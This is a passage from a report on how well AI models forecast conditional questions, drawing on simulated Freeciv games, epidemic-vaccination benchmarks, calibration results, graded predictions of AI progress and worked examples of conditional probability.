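The bottom row suggests that most of the models' error came from misjudging the game in the first place, since someone who knew the true starting probability and ignored the fact would have been off by only 12 points. The baseline also had an advantage, because it used results from seven other games that the models had never seen. It beat every model on ordinary Freeciv questions of middling probability too. The test shows that the models were poor at forecasting Freeciv and at judging how much a fact matters, but not that they were worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

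### Vaccination in a simulated epidemic

To study interventions, where someone brings the condition about from outside, Lee and colleagues created four epidemics with the disease simulator Starsim, each in a region of 5,000 people. The models received a report on the first 20 days that gave the infection rate and explained how the disease spread. On day 21, a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population would receive a vaccine that cut the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%. The models forecast how many more people would catch the disease by day 40 or day 60, giving a range of percentiles.

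All 23 models with forecasts for every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. On a scale where zero is perfect, they averaged about 0.7 and the baseline scored 2.86. The baseline came from other epidemics, so a model could have beaten it just by fitting this epidemic better. By a stricter test, 22 of the 23 models still used the condition well, because their forecasts with the vaccine were more accurate than their own no-vaccine forecasts would have been.

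These results don't show that AI models are better at interventions than at ordinary conditionals. Vaccinating half the population changes an epidemic enormously, so a forecast that ignores it will be badly wrong, whereas most of the facts in Freeciv had little effect on the outcome and could be ignored without much loss of accuracy. The epidemic was also much easier to understand because the report gave the rules. Even so, when there was no vaccine, only seven of the 24 models beat a forecast from textbook equations that used only the numbers in the report.

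### From simulated worlds to the real one

Simulations can test both branches of a condition and whether a forecaster knows how much the condition matters, but not whether the forecaster understands the real economy. Freeciv's civilizations follow fixed rules, whereas companies and governments change their behavior when AI improves. The models' training data probably also included these simulators. But the test may be too hard in one respect, because the replays start from everything in the saved game while the models get only a summary, so even a perfect forecaster would make some errors.

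There is some evidence that skill on the benchmark carries over to real-world forecasting. The models' ranking on the whole benchmark closely matched their ranking on two of three real-world leaderboards. But more capable models tend to do better on every test, and after Lee and colleagues adjusted for this, the remaining link was too uncertain to confirm.

Models have set their 75th percentiles too low in both simulated and real data. Results should exceed a 75th percentile no more than a quarter of the time, but they did so 56% of the time for quantities in Freeciv 150 turns ahead, such as the number of cities captured, and 82% of the time for historical US measles cases 20 weeks ahead. Most of the Freeciv quantities grow strongly, and so does an epidemic in its early stages. A model that underestimates how far growth can go may make the same mistake about an economy with exponentially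 improving AI, though nobody has tested that.

The models made the opposite mistake with rare events. In the city simulator Micropolis, their forecasts averaged between 5% and 30%, depending on the model, for events whose true chance averaged 1.5%. This is a reason to be cautious about an AI model's estimate of the chance of a disaster if AI progress stays on trend.

Real-world evidence on AI systems and conditional questions is scarcer. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The Freeciv results complicate this explanation, because all 24 models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction, including some, such as GPT-4.1, that were available when the institute ran its test. The results may differ because the Freeciv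 models learned that something had happened, whereas models answering a conditional question have to suppose it. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, but would not guess whether current systems were better or worse at conditionals than an average smart person. They are working on a new test that should give a better measure within months.

There is no comparable score for people. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026), an earlier version of the benchmark, included a pilot with ten people who answered 24 Freeciv questions. Their average forecast was about as accurate as giving every possible answer the same probability. The group was too small to compare with the models, and the questions were not conditional.

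### Forecasts of AI progress itself

Forecasts of the pace of AI have a longer track record than forecasts conditional on it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, though not by much. What they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Many people had accused Todd of believing company leaders' hype, but Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress, although they were better than most.

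According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November. This doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20. But the result would have been ten times as likely if the true chance had been 50%, and it fits the pattern Todd found.

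The misses are not independent, so their number makes the pattern look stronger than it is. One unexpectedly fast year can make dozens of forecasts about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics too low at once. Alexander also notes that some experts don't think AI is unusually hard to forecast. An earlier analysis by Metaculus found that its AI forecasts clearly beat simple baselines, with a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions, compared with 0.25 for always guessing 50%.

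Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027* was a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, after more data came in.

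Whether a forecast was too slow or too fast can also depend on the measure. In January 2026, Cotra gave an 80th percentile of about 40 hours for METR's time horizon at the end of the year. By March, Cotra was guessing more than 100 hours, which made the January forecast much too cautious on that measure. But Naam found that the tasks AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI were less than a hundredth as long as *AI 2027* implied. Someone who bet against exponential progress in 2025 could have lost if the condition was about benchmarks but won if it was about real work.

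### When the condition is wrong and the conditional is right

Forecasters can badly underestimate the chance that AI stays on trend and still be right about what follows if it does. Suppose the true chance of staying on trend is 80% and both of Ruth's conditional forecasts are correct. The overall chance of high growth is then

0.80 × 0.44 + 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.384.

A skeptic accepts both of her conditional forecasts but gives AI only a 10% chance of staying on trend. The skeptic's overall forecast is

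0.10 × 0.44 + 0.90 × 0.16 = 0.188.

That is about 20 points too low, even though the skeptic made no mistake about economics. When the conditional forecasts are right, the error in P(Y) equals the error in P(X) multiplied by the gap between the branches, here 0.70 × 0.28. A wrong P(X) therefore distorts the overall forecast more when the condition has a larger effect on Y.

A treasury that sees AI stay on trend can still plan using the skeptic's conditional forecast of 44%. It could not have worked out that figure from the skeptic's overall forecast of 19%.

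An accurate overall forecast doesn't show that its parts are accurate. Lena's 30% forecast for high growth combines a 20% chance that AI stays on trend with a 70% chance of high growth if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Suppose the true figures are 80%, 33.5% and 16%. The overall chance is still 30%, because her low estimate for AI offsets her high estimates for growth. But if AI does stay on trend, her 70% forecast for high growth will be more than twice the true probability.

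A forecaster who misjudges the condition can also get the conditional forecast wrong. "On trend" in the draft question covers doubling times from 3.6 to 7 months. Suppose high growth has a 52% chance at the fast end of that range and a 36% chance at the slow end. If both ends are equally likely, the conditional probability is 44%. A skeptic who expects AI to stay on trend only barely, if at all, might give the slow end 90% of the weight and arrive at about 38%. Similarly, in the economists' survey, those who thought rapid progress more likely also expected it to raise growth more.

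In March 2025, Todd argued that four drivers of AI progress, including larger training runs and better tools for AI agents, would keep working through 2028, and estimated what AI could do by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. The condition has held so far, as all four drivers have kept working, but the estimates were too low.

Question writers can limit this problem by making the condition narrower. If the condition specified a doubling time between 3.6 and 4 months, even a skeptic would have to picture the fast end of the range. But a narrower condition is less likely to be met, so fewer of the forecasts that depend on it will be scored.
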